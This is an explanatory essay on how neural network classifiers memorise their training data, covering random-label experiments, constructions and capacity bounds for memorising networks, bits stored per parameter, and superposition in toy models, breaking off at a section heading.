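# Classifiers that fit a dataset by memorising it, and whether they are interpretable

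## What does it mean for a classifier to memorise its dataset?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed set. It may label e-mails "spam" or "not spam", for example, or label photographs as one of ten kinds of object. Engineers now rarely write classifiers by hand. Instead, they collect a training set of examples whose correct labels they know, and run an algorithm that adjusts the program until its outputs match those labels. They then test the program on held-out examples, which are of the same kind but were not used in training. Training accuracy is the share of training examples that the program labels correctly, and a program with 100% training accuracy has a perfect fit.

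A classifier memorises an example when it gets it right by storing a record of it rather than by applying a rule that covers it. It generalises when it uses regularities learned from old examples to get new ones right. Neural networks can do both, often at once. If a network only memorises, anyone can say in one sentence what it does on its dataset, yet it may consist of a million numbers that nobody can make sense of. It is therefore not obvious whether such a network is interpretable, meaning roughly that a person can understand it.

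### Two programs with the same score

Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 small drawings, each of a triangle or a square. One program, the list program, contains all 1,000 drawings with their labels. Given a drawing, it searches for an identical one and prints its label, or prints "square" if it finds no match. Another, the corner program, counts corners and prints "triangle" for three and "square" for four, without storing any drawings.

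Both programs score 100%. They give the same 1,000 answers on the dataset, so no statistic of those answers can distinguish them. A bigger dataset does not help if someone extends the list to match. To tell the programs apart, one has to read the code or try a drawing that is not on the list. Given a new triangle, for example, the corner program answers correctly and the list program prints "square".

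Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, a standard textbook, write the list program as a formula. For training examples x₁, …, xₘ with labels y₁, …, yₘ, each 0 or 1, the predictor is

h(x) = yᵢ if x equals some xᵢ, and h(x) = 0 otherwise.

A classifier that memorises its dataset has zero training error on every possible sample, but it can do badly on new data. Suppose it learns to tell tasty papayas (label 1) from bad ones by colour and softness. Papayas are spread evenly over a region of area 2, and the tasty ones fill an inner square of area 1, so half of all papayas are tasty. The classifier answers "tasty" only at the finitely many points it has stored as tasty, and a new papaya has probability zero of matching one of them. It therefore calls every new papaya bad, which is wrong for the tasty half, so its true error is 1/2, no better than a coin toss.

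Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a spam filter that stores every message a user has marked as spam and discards exact repeats. They grant that this is sometimes useful, but the filter has no basis for classifying a message it has not seen before, whereas one that has extracted telltale words from the old spam can at least guess. More generally, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that any number of classifiers can fit a given dataset perfectly and still behave differently on unseen inputs.

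### What a network consists of

We can settle the question for the two drawing programs by reading their code. We can also read a neural network's code, but it only specifies a long series of multiplications and additions. Whatever the network has learned is in the numbers it multiplies by.

The basic unit is the neuron. It takes several numbers as input, multiplies each by a weight of its own, adds the results together with one more number, the bias, and then applies a simple function to the sum. In the common ReLU neuron (short for rectified linear unit), that function leaves a positive sum alone and turns a negative one into zero:

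output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

A ReLU neuron only adds a bias to the weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, bias 0.5, and inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The weighted inputs are 0.10, 0.18 and 0.09, and adding the bias gives 0.87, which a ReLU neuron outputs unchanged. If the bias were −0.5, the sum would be −0.13 and the neuron would output 0.

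A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a network of neurons arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input, which for an image is the brightness of each pixel. Each neuron in a later layer receives the outputs of all the neurons in the layer before it. The last layer produces one number per label, and the network's answer is the label with the largest number.

Training starts from random weights. The algorithm, usually a version of stochastic gradient descent, runs a small batch of training examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels, and shifts every weight and bias slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over many passes through the training set. Any weights that reduce the error are acceptable, whether they encode a list of the training examples or a general rule.

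### Labels drawn by lot

On ordinary data, it is hard to tell which of the two a trained network ends up with, because the data contain both patterns and oddities. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, removed the patterns. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 held out. They replaced the label of every training image with one of the ten classes drawn at random, and kept these labels fixed throughout training. They then trained standard image networks on the result, using the same settings as for the true labels.

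The random labels have no connection with the pictures, so one photograph of a frog may be labelled "truck" and the next "deer". The accuracies below, in per cent, show that training still did not stall. They all come from runs without the usual measures against overfitting.

| Network | Weights and biases | True labels: training | True labels: held-out | Random labels: training | Random labels: held-out |
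|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small Alexnet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Inception and Alexnet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights to every patch of an image. The MLP in the last row takes 2,352 inputs, since each image is cropped to 28 by 28 pixels with three colour values per pixel. Its hidden layer has 512 neurons, each with 2,352 weights and a bias, which makes 1,204,736 parameters. The ten output neurons add 5,130, which brings the network to about 24 parameters per training image.

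The networks trained on random labels all classify at least 99% of their training images correctly, but only about 10% of held-out images, which is what guessing would achieve with ten classes. Because the labels are random, the networks can't have reached those training scores by learning a rule about frogs or trucks. They must have stored, in some form, which label goes with which image.

When Zhang and colleagues replaced the photographs with random noise, the networks still fitted the labels, and the error began to fall sooner than with real photographs. They suggest that noise images are easier to tell apart because they differ from one another more than two photographs of cats do. When they randomised only a fraction of the labels, the networks fitted the training set perfectly at every fraction, but the error on held-out images rose steadily towards 90% as that fraction grew. Fitting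 random labels took longer than fitting true ones, but only by a small constant factor.

They also tried ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network correctly predicted 95.20% of the random training labels, about 1.22 million, but its accuracy on held-out images was 0.11%, where guessing gives 0.1%. Common methods for discouraging memorisation made a modest difference. With dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and weight decay, which penalises large weights, the network still got 91.18% of the random training labels right. The one exception was Alexnet with weight decay, which failed to fit the random labels on CIFAR-10.

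The result shocked theorists. It won a best paper award at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, in 2017, and a 2026 retrospective on the Alignment Forum is titled *the paper that killed deep learning theory*. In classical theory, a learning algorithm performs well on new data because it chooses from a simple class of functions. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, if training could only reach a simple class of networks, random labels should have led to many training errors. They did not, yet the same networks do well on real photographs.

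Researchers dispute how much of this is peculiar to neural networks. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that generalisation never needed rethinking. A Gaussian process, an older statistical method that predicts from similarities between inputs, also fits CIFAR-10 perfectly when some of the labels are wrong, and still does reasonably well on new images. Wilson disputes the explanation of generalisation but accepts that networks can fit noise. If he is right, many other kinds of model can too, which makes memorising classifiers more common.

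All four networks in the table reach 100% training accuracy on the true labels, but on new images one is right almost 86% of the time and another about half the time. A network that fits its training set perfectly may generalise well or not at all, so training accuracy alone does not show that it has merely memorised.

### Tasks that only memory can solve

Training on random labels is an example of what Google DeepMind's interpretability team calls a pure memorisation task. In such a task, the training examples don't help predict the labels of unseen examples, except by showing how common each label is. The team's example is that knowing LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers is little help in naming Donovan Mitchell's team.

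Base rates matter because they can raise held-out accuracy even when the task is pure memorisation. If 90% of the random labels were "cat", a network could score 90% on held-out images by always answering "cat". Held-out accuracy should therefore be compared with the score achievable by knowing only the label frequencies, which is 10% for ten equally common labels.

Whether a task is pure memorisation depends on the task, not on the program that solves it. Classifying the drawings of triangles and squares is not a pure memorisation task, because counting corners works on new drawings, even though the list program memorises them. A pure memorisation task has no such rule that works on new examples. Google DeepMind's team illustrates the difference with two sets of coloured dots. In one, the colours form a checkerboard, and a new dot most likely has the colour of the cluster it falls in. In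 the other, the team assigned the colours at random, so the only way to classify the dots is to remember each one. The team describes this difference in terms of features, which are properties of an input. A microfeature, such as "is LeBron James", picks out a single example or a tiny cluster, while a macrofeature, such as "lies in this square of the checkerboard", applies to many examples. A pure memorisation task has no macrofeature that helps with the answer.

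Real tasks seldom require pure memorisation. Most English nouns form the plural with "s", but a learner must memorise exceptions such as "children". Even an athlete's name may give a slight clue to their sport through the culture it comes from. The team calls such cases memorisation with rules of thumb. The random-label experiments avoid this complication because the experimenters assigned the labels at random. Some property of the images will still correlate slightly with the labels by chance in any finite sample, but the correlation will not extend to new images.

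### What, how and elsewhere

After the small Inception network has been trained on random labels, the sentence "it returns the stored label" completely describes its behaviour on its dataset. With that sentence and the list of 50,000 labels, we can predict every answer correctly, and we could do so just as well if the network had a billion weights. Does having such a description make the network interpretable?

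One reason to hesitate is that the description fits too many programs. The corner program also returns the label in the table for each drawing in its dataset. The word "stored" suggests that a program searches a list and reads out the label, but the only evidence for the sentence is that its answers match the table.

Suppose a dataset has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the correct output is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The whole dataset has four rows. Jurafsky and Martin show a network of ReLU neurons that reproduces it. One hidden neuron computes A = max(0, x₁ + x₂), another computes B = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the output is max(0, A − 2B). This counting network counts the ones and subtracts two if there are two. A difference network can instead use A = max(0, x₁ − x₂), B = max(0, x₂ − x₁) and output A + B, which is the distance between the inputs. The two networks agree on all four rows,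 but for the input (0.5, 0.5), which is not in the dataset, the counting network outputs 1 and the difference network outputs 0.

The four-row table specifies what a network outputs on its dataset. It doesn't specify how the weights produce those outputs, since a network could do so by counting or by taking a difference, which are different calculations. It also doesn't specify what the network does on inputs outside the dataset. Even the outputs on every possible input would not determine the weights. If we double the weights leading into A in the counting network and halve the weight leading out of it, every output stays the same.

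The same gaps appear in networks of realistic size. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained twenty networks from different random starting weights on the same random labels. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images but gave confident, conflicting answers on new ones. Google DeepMind's team studied how a language model, Pythia 2.8B, recalls the sports of 1,500 athletes, and traced the recall to five layers with about 50,000 neurons. They knew which sport the model gave for each name but could not fully explain how the layers produced it.

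A person can understand the list program by reading it once. Its table gives the outputs, its search procedure is the mechanism, and its default answer covers any input not in the table. For a network trained on random labels, only the table is known from the start, because the experimenters wrote it before training began. How the weights reproduce the table and how the network will classify a new image are still unexplained, so it is unclear whether having the table amounts to understanding the network.

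## How can weights store arbitrary examples, and how many fit?

Anyone who has a table of examples can build a network that reproduces it by writing the weights by hand instead of training them. The easiest method gives each example its own neuron.

Suppose the inputs are images, each scaled so that the squares of its pixel values add up to 1. A neuron can detect one training image if its weights are a copy of that image's pixel values. The weighted sum then equals 1 for that image and less than 1 for every other, with smaller sums for images that differ more. If the closest other training image scores 0.6, a bias of −0.8 makes the neuron output 0.2 on its own image and 0 on the rest of the dataset. The output layer multiplies that 0.2 by a weight chosen to give the class number. With ten classes numbered 0 to 9, an image of class 7 gets the output weight 35, because 35 × 0.2 = 7. A network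 with one neuron built this way for each training image adds up their contributions and outputs the right class number on the whole dataset.

This network is close to a neural version of the list program. Each neuron holds one entry, and an image unlike all the stored ones gets 0, the default answer. The design is wasteful because a detector for an image of d pixels needs d weights, a bias and an output weight, so n images take n(d + 2) numbers. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, the size of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, that is 47,160,000. The scaling also turns images that differ only in brightness into the same input, so they can't have different labels.

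### One direction for every neuron

Most of those 47 million numbers are copies of pixels. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the random-label experiments, also proved that a network can do without the copies. Their theorem covers any n distinct points in d dimensions, with any real numbers as labels, and it needs one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and 2n + d weights. All the neurons share one list of d input weights, a, and differ only in their thresholds:

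f(z) = w₁ · max(0, a·z − b₁) + w₂ · max(0, a·z − b₂) + … + wₙ · max(0, a·z − bₙ)

Here a·z is the sum of the inputs weighted by a. This number is the position of the point z on a line. The formula has d numbers in a, n thresholds b and n output weights w.

The positions have to be distinct, since points at the same position would get the same output. Two points share a position only if a is perpendicular to the difference between them. Each pair therefore rules out one hyperplane of directions, and finitely many hyperplanes can't fill the space, so a random choice of a almost surely gives every point a different position.

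Now sort the points by position, t₁ < t₂ < … < tₙ, and interleave the thresholds: b₁ goes below t₁, b₂ between t₁ and t₂, and so on. The first point then activates only the first neuron, the second point activates the first two, and the last point activates all n. This gives one equation per label:

y₁ = w₁(t₁ − b₁)

y₂ = w₁(t₂ − b₁) + w₂(t₂ − b₂)

y₃ = w₁(t₃ − b₁) + w₂(t₃ − b₂) + w₃(t₃ − b₃)

and so on down to yₙ. Mathematicians call such a system triangular. The first equation has one unknown, w₁. Once we know it, the second has one unknown, w₂, and we can carry on to the end. Each step divides by tᵢ − bᵢ, which is never zero, so a solution exists whatever the labels are.

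Suppose four points at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 have labels 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. The first equation is 1 = 0.5w₁, so w₁ = 2. The second is 0 = 1.5 × 2 + 0.5w₂, so w₂ = −6. The third is 0 = 2.5 × 2 − 1.5 × 6 + 0.5w₃, so w₃ = 8, and the fourth similarly gives w₄ = −6. The table below lists each neuron's output, and the last column gives the sum of these outputs weighted by 2, −6, 8 and −6.

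| Position | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Network output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 − 9 + 4 = 0 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 7 − 15 + 12 − 3 = 1 |
| 2.5 (unseen) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 − 6 = −2 |

The network outputs the correct label for all four stored points. The unseen point lies halfway between two points labelled 0, but the network outputs −2 there, which isn't one of the labels. The data don't determine that value. If we move the third threshold from 2.5 to 2.1 and solve again, the network still fits all four points, but its output at 2.5 becomes about −0.22.

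It is also hard to say where any one label is stored in this network, even though we wrote its weights by hand. If the first label changes from 1 to 0, only one output weight changes in the detector scheme. Here all four change, from 2, −6, 8, −6 to 0, 0, 0, 2, because each equation uses the solutions of the earlier ones.

For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, the construction takes 2 × 60,000 + 784 = 120,784 weights, counting the shared list a once. In an ordinary MLP, every neuron has its own copy of those input weights, so the total rises to n(d + 2), or about 47 million. Zhang and colleagues also show that a network with k layers needs only about n/k neurons per layer, while the total number of weights stays proportional to n + d.

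Their experiments show that trained networks can't be using this scheme. The MLP with one hidden layer fitted nearly all its random labels with 512 neurons, while the construction would need 50,000. The trained network had nearly a hundred images for each neuron.

### Fewer neurons

Theorists had known for decades that one neuron can help memorise many examples. Early results concerned threshold units, which output 1 if the weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Eric Baum proved in *On the capabilities of multilayer perceptrons* (1988) that one hidden layer of n/d such units, rounded up, can split n points in d dimensions into two classes in any way. For our 60,000 images, 77 units are enough.

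Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues (2020) describe the method in *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks*. A flat surface, or hyperplane, can be drawn through any d points from the rarer class, just as a line can be drawn through any two points in a plane. Two threshold units with the same input weights and slightly different thresholds can mark a thin slab around that hyperplane, because their difference is 1 inside the slab and 0 outside. The rarer class has at most n/2 points, so n/(2d) slabs, each using two units, cover it. In the example, each slab picks out 784 images that have nothing in common except that they lie on the same hyperplane.

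The theorem requires the points to be in general position, meaning that no hyperplane contains more than d of them. Otherwise the slab might also contain points of the other class. Real images can easily violate this condition. For example, if one corner pixel is black in every image, all the images lie on a single hyperplane.

Bubeck and colleagues extend Baum's two-class result to ReLU neurons and arbitrary real labels, again for points in general position. Their network uses four neurons for every d points, or 308 neurons for the 60,000 images. Its weights have to be large, because each slab must be thin enough to miss every other point, and marking a thin slab requires steep slopes. Bubeck and colleagues measure the size of the weights by multiplying each neuron's output weight by the length of its input weight vector and summing over neurons. For random points and labels, they find that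 the slab network's total is at least of order n√n, while no network can get below order √n.

Without general position, a network with one hidden layer can need almost as many neurons as there are points to fit. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, prove that no ReLU network with one hidden layer of n − 3 neurons or fewer can fit every dataset of n distinct points. For example, if the points lie on a line and their labels alternate between high and low, the output has to bend at nearly every point, but each ReLU neuron can add only one bend along that line.

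A second hidden layer changes this because its neurons can bend an output that the first layer has already bent. Yun and colleagues show that two hidden layers of about 2√n ReLU neurons each can fit any n distinct points with labels between −1 and 1. Their construction gives each point its own pattern of active neurons, and the number of points it can fit grows with the product of the two widths. They also prove that no network with two hidden layers can exceed this number by more than a constant factor. For the 60,000 images, 492 neurons per layer are enough. With a third hidden layer to sort the results into classes, a network with layers of 2,000, 2,000 and 4,000 neurons could memorise a million images in 1,000 classes, about the size of ImageNet.

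These networks have few neurons but still more than n connections, about 629,000 for the 60,000 images. Baum's slabs also save neurons rather than weights, since each of the 77 units has 784 input weights and the total comes to about 60,500.

### Fewer weights

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, show that a network can fit n arbitrary labels with about √n weights, up to logarithmic factors. Their network is 12 neurons wide and of order √n layers deep. The points must lie within a fixed distance of the origin and at least some distance δ apart, the labels must come from a finite set, and the number of dimensions can't exceed order √n.

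Like the network of Zhang and colleagues, this one first projects the points onto a line, but it then packs many examples into each weight. In decimal, the four-point dataset above would become two integers, 1234 for the positions and 1001 for the labels. Given the input 3, the network strips digits off 1234 until it finds a match at the third digit, then outputs the third digit of 1001, which is 0. The real construction works in binary. It sorts the points into blocks, writes two long integers for each block, and uses the depth of the network to find the right block and read the integers bit by bit, which is closer to literally searching a list than what the other networks do.

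The network needs fewer weights because each one is longer. For 60,000 images, each block holds about 61. At four bits per label, the label integer is then about 245 bits long, and the position integer is more than 2,000 bits long. Software usually stores a weight in 16 or 32 bits. Vardi and colleagues prove that a network with W weights of B bits each can fit at most about WB + W log W arbitrary two-class labels, so a network that fits n such labels with √n weights needs about √n bits per weight.

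Projecting points onto a line also requires high numerical precision. A lemma that Vardi and colleagues use guarantees that, for n points in d dimensions, there is a direction in which no two points come closer than √(8/(πd))/n² times their original distance. For our images that factor is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹, and a 32-bit number has only about seven significant decimal digits. Zhang and colleagues' construction, which has 120,784 weights, would therefore probably fail on an ordinary computer unless the weights were stored with extra digits.

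The table compares the constructions on 60,000 images of 784 pixels.

| Construction | Hidden neurons | Weights and biases | Condition on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector per image | 60,000 | 47,160,000 | Distinct after scaling to equal length |
| Zhang and colleagues | 60,000 | 120,784, with shared input weights | Distinct |
| Baum | 77 threshold units | about 60,500 | General position, two classes |
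| Bubeck and colleagues | 308 | about 242,000 | General position |
| Yun and colleagues | 984 in two layers | about 629,000 | Distinct |
| Vardi and colleagues | 12 per layer, of order √n layers | of order √n, each very long | Bounded and separated |

The result in the last row depends on the separation condition. Sontag proved in 1997 that a network of standard neurons needs of order n weights to fit every possible set of n points. Yang and Yang (2026) show in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* that if the gap δ shrinks no faster than a power of n, networks of width W and depth L can memorise the data when W²L² is about n, up to logarithmic factors. Such a network has roughly W²L weights, or n/L, so doubling the depth halves the number of weights. If some points are exponentially close together, W²L must be of order n even in a deep network.

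*The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2020) points out that a few neurons with a saw-shaped response can fit any generic dataset to any fixed accuracy. Such constructions are fragile. If the weights are limited in size and the outputs must differ from zero by a margin, the capacity is again close to the number of weights.

All these theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Vardi and colleagues leave that question open for their own network. Finding such weights would also be undesirable, because the resulting network may not generalise. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks* that for almost any source of data there is a memorising network with about √n weights that does not generalise. They also show that for any fixed width there are data of higher dimension on which no memorising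 network of that width generalises.

### The number of bits in the labels

However cleverly we arrange the weights, they have to hold the labels somehow, and we can count how much room that takes. If each of n examples can have any of k labels, there are kⁿ possible tables. A network with W weights of b bits each has at most 2^(bW) different settings, and each setting produces one table. To be able to produce every table, the network needs at least as many settings as there are tables. Taking logarithms, as *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) does in a short proof, gives

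bW ≥ n · log₂(k).

For 50,000 examples and ten classes, the right-hand side is 50,000 × 3.32, or about 166,000 bits. That is some 21 kilobytes.

A network that falls short of the bound by 100 bits can fit at most one in 2¹⁰⁰ of the possible tables, so it will almost certainly fail to fit labels drawn at random. It may still fit labels that follow a rule, because it can store the rule instead of each label.

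The bound covers the labels, not the images. At one byte per colour value, the cropped CIFAR-10 training images take up about 118 megabytes, over 5,000 times as much as their labels. The list program has to store all the images to compare new ones with them. A network only has to give the right output for each image, so it need not contain anything that would let us reconstruct the images. It may therefore lack the stored inputs that a lookup table has.

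Baum gave a version of this bound in 1988 and also considered weights of unlimited precision. These help threshold networks very little, because the networks still need at least n/log₂(n) weights for two classes. A threshold unit outputs only whether a sum reaches the threshold, so these networks can't extract the digits of a long weight one by one, as the ReLU network of Vardi and colleagues does.

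### Bits per weight in practice

A weight of 32 bits could in principle hold 32 bits of labels. Measured figures are far lower, and the oldest one is an exact theorem about a single threshold unit. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many of the 2ᴺ ways of splitting N points into two classes such a unit can produce. With d adjustable weights and points in general position, the number is

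C(N, d) = 2 · [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1) ].

With two weights and four points, this gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 possible splits. The share is exactly one half whenever N = 2d, and for large d it drops steeply around that point. A unit with 1,000 weights can produce about 99% of the splits of 1,900 points but only 1.5% of the splits of 2,100, according to an approximation in the notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*. Cover therefore put the capacity at two random patterns per weight, which is 2 bits per weight because a two-class label is one bit.

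Cover also asked how a unit that fits its training points would classify a new one. He called the new point ambiguous if two settings of the weights could both fit the training points but classify the new point differently. He found that with random labels, almost every new point stays ambiguous until the training set is large compared with the number of weights. This is the single-unit version of the problem at position 2.5 above.

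*Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025), by the blogger BorisTheBrave, also reports a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter. Its toy model learns a square table of random bits with m rows and m columns. The network receives a row and a column, each coded as a list of numbers, adds the two lists, passes the sum through one layer of ReLU neurons and predicts the bit. Over a reasonable range of sizes, training reached a perfect fit once the network had about m²/2 parameters for the table's m² bits.

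BorisTheBrave also tried to write such networks by hand. Suppose the rows of the table are 111, 010 and 101. One neuron can output 1 when the row is first or third and the column is first or third, and 0 otherwise. A second can output 1 for the first two rows in the middle column. Their outputs add up to the target table. Trained networks seem to do something similar but messier, with fractional values and neurons that subtract as well as add. The best hand-written scheme stored 1.58 bits per parameter. Trained networks stored about a quarter more, and BorisTheBrave could not construct or explain a scheme that matched them.

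Language models appear to store more. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and nothing about one sequence helps to predict another. When a trained model assigns high probability to the correct tokens, a sequence can be encoded in fewer bits, and Morris and colleagues added up the bits saved over the whole dataset. The total rose with the size of the dataset, then levelled off at a value roughly proportional to the size of the model, about 3.6 bits per parameter.

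They then doubled the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits. Capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter on average, so almost none of the added precision went into storage. Training therefore doesn't exploit long weights the way Vardi and colleagues' construction does. Morris and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds, because gradient descent may miss better solutions. Their measure also counts partial memorisation, whereas Cover and BorisTheBrave counted only complete fits. For example, a model that has narrowed a token down to two candidates is credited with ten of that token's eleven bits, though it may still guess wrong.

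The rate differs in other set-ups. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for small transformers on random labels, and *Local Redundancy* (2026) finds 1.0 for an image classifier and 1.7 for a model of time series. The rate also depends on the length of training. In earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, language models stored 2 bits per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times, and 1 bit after training on it 100 times.

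Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, doubt that models store a fixed amount of information per parameter. They attribute the linear relationship between capacity and parameter count in earlier studies to short training and poorly tuned settings. They trained small transformers on random facts for up to 40,000 passes and looked for the narrowest one that could learn every fact. From 45 facts up to 49,920, the width needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, which means capacity grows exponentially with width if width is all that matters.

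This result is consistent with the counting bound. Basareh and colleagues report the embedding table, which holds a list of trainable numbers for every person, place or relation, separately from the other weights. In their experiments, the table grows with the number of facts, while the other weights grow only as the square of a logarithm. At any fixed precision, that is too few weights to hold all the facts as their number rises. The embedding table must therefore hold most of the information, and the total number of parameters, including the table, grows at least in proportion to the number of facts. Their result is good evidence that earlier studies trained for too short a time, but weaker evidence that a weight can hold much more than a few bits. An image classifier has no such table, because its inputs are pixels and it gets no new weights when the dataset grows.

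At 3.6 bits per weight, the 166,000 bits of random CIFAR-10 labels would fit into about 46,000 weights, and at 0.78 bits per weight, into about 213,000. These rates come from other kinds of network, so they are only a rough guide. Zhang and colleagues' small Inception network has about 1.65 million weights, or about ten for each bit of the labels. At 32 bits each, the weights take up about 52.8 million bits. Knowing every label could determine at most 166,000 of those bits, or 0.3%. Much of the rest is trivial, such as the last digits of a weight or the order of the neurons, but it leaves ample room for networks to store the same labels in quite different ways.

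## What do trained networks do when they memorise?

In the list program, every entry is separate, so deleting one drawing or changing its label doesn't affect the answers to the other 999. A network trained on random labels also memorises them, but gradient descent set its weights, and nothing in that procedure requires separate entries. The MLP with 512 hidden neurons had far too few to give each image its own neuron, but it might still store each image separately in some other way.

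### More features than neurons

A layer of m neurons outputs m numbers, so we can treat its output as a point in a space of m dimensions. Many interpretability researchers think that networks represent a feature as a direction in that space, so that the point lies further in that direction when the feature is more strongly present. At most m directions can be at right angles to one another. If a layer represents more than m features, some of their directions therefore can't be at right angles, and researchers call this superposition.

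The smallest case is two features stored in one number. Suppose neither feature is ever negative, and the network stores only their difference, h = f₁ − f₂. One ReLU neuron reads f₁ as max(0, h) and another reads f₂ as max(0, −h). If f₁ is 0.7 and f₂ is 0, h is 0.7 and both readings are correct. If f₁ is 0.7 and f₂ is 0.5, h is 0.2, and the readings of 0.2 and 0 are both wrong. This error is called interference. It does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because the two then rarely occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that the ReLU readings become almost perfect as the features get sparser, while any readout without a ReLU misses at least half of each feature's variance.

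Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were usually present, the network put the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Larger spaces have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with m.

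It is less certain how much of this happens in large networks. Many of their neurons respond to several unrelated things, as we would expect from superposition. But Shi and colleagues point out that other mechanisms also produce such neurons, and that researchers have not measured how much each mechanism contributes.

Memorisation suits superposition unusually well. An input can match at most one training example, so if a network represented each example as a feature with its own direction, no two of these features would be present together to interfere. Each feature would be as sparse as possible, because it would be present in only one training input.

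### Polygons of training examples

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, looked for such data-point features at the AI company Anthropic. Their inputs were lists of 10,000 numbers, each standing for one feature. Each number was 0 with probability 0.999 and otherwise random between 0 and 1, so an input had about ten active features. They then scaled every input to length 1. The network was

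h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W has 2 rows and 10,000 columns, so it compresses the input x to a point h on a plane. Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, expands h back into 10,000 numbers. The vector b holds 10,000 biases. Training adjusts W and b to make the output x′ as close as possible to x. The network is not a classifier, because its target output for each example is the example itself.

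Elhage and colleagues had trained a similar network on an unlimited supply of new examples, so memorising any one of them didn't help. Henighan and colleagues instead trained theirs on a fixed dataset of T examples for 50,000 updates, each using the whole dataset.

For small T, a plot of the columns of W, one point per feature, showed a disordered scatter. A plot of the hidden points h, one point per training example, showed a regular polygon with T corners, so the network represented each example with its own direction.

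A calculation shows why a polygon can store the examples. Two inputs of this kind seldom share an active feature, so we can assume that no two stored examples do. In a pentagon storing five examples, one at each corner, let r² = 1.447 be the squared distance from the centre to each corner. When example 1 comes in, WᵀWx is a mixture of all five examples, each weighted by r² times the cosine of the angle between its corner and example 1's. The biases then subtract 0.447 of every stored example, and the ReLU removes whatever is negative, which leaves only example 1.

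| Stored example | Angle from example 1 | Share in the mixture | After the bias | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.447 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 5 | 72° | 0.447 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 144° | −1.171 | −1.618 | 0 |

The output is exactly example 1, and by symmetry the same weights recover the other four. The method works for any number of corners, T, if r² = 1/(1 − cos(360°/T)), but r² grows quickly with T. With 1,000 examples, the correct one has a share of about 50,661 and its neighbours about 50,660, so the output depends on a small difference between large numbers. Henighan and colleagues therefore say that the network could store any number of such examples only if its arithmetic were infinitely precise.

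This is much more like a table than the hand-written networks that put all their examples on a line are. We can delete example 5 from the pentagon by setting the weights of its active features to zero, and the other four are still classified correctly. Adding a sixth example is harder, because the others have to move closer together and every bias has to change.

To measure how far each example has a direction to itself, Henighan and colleagues define its dimensionality:

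Dᵢ = |hᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²

Here hᵢ is the hidden point of example i, ĥᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all training examples, including i. An example whose hidden vector is orthogonal to all the others has dimensionality 1. If ten examples lie at the same point, each has dimensionality 1/10. In the pentagon, the squared cosines are 1, 0.095 (twice) and 0.655 (twice), which add up to 2.5, so each example has dimensionality 1/2.5 = 2/5. In general, T examples share the two dimensions equally, at 2/T each, and small datasets produced the expected values. The same formula works for features if we replace the hidden points with the columns of W.

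### Larger datasets

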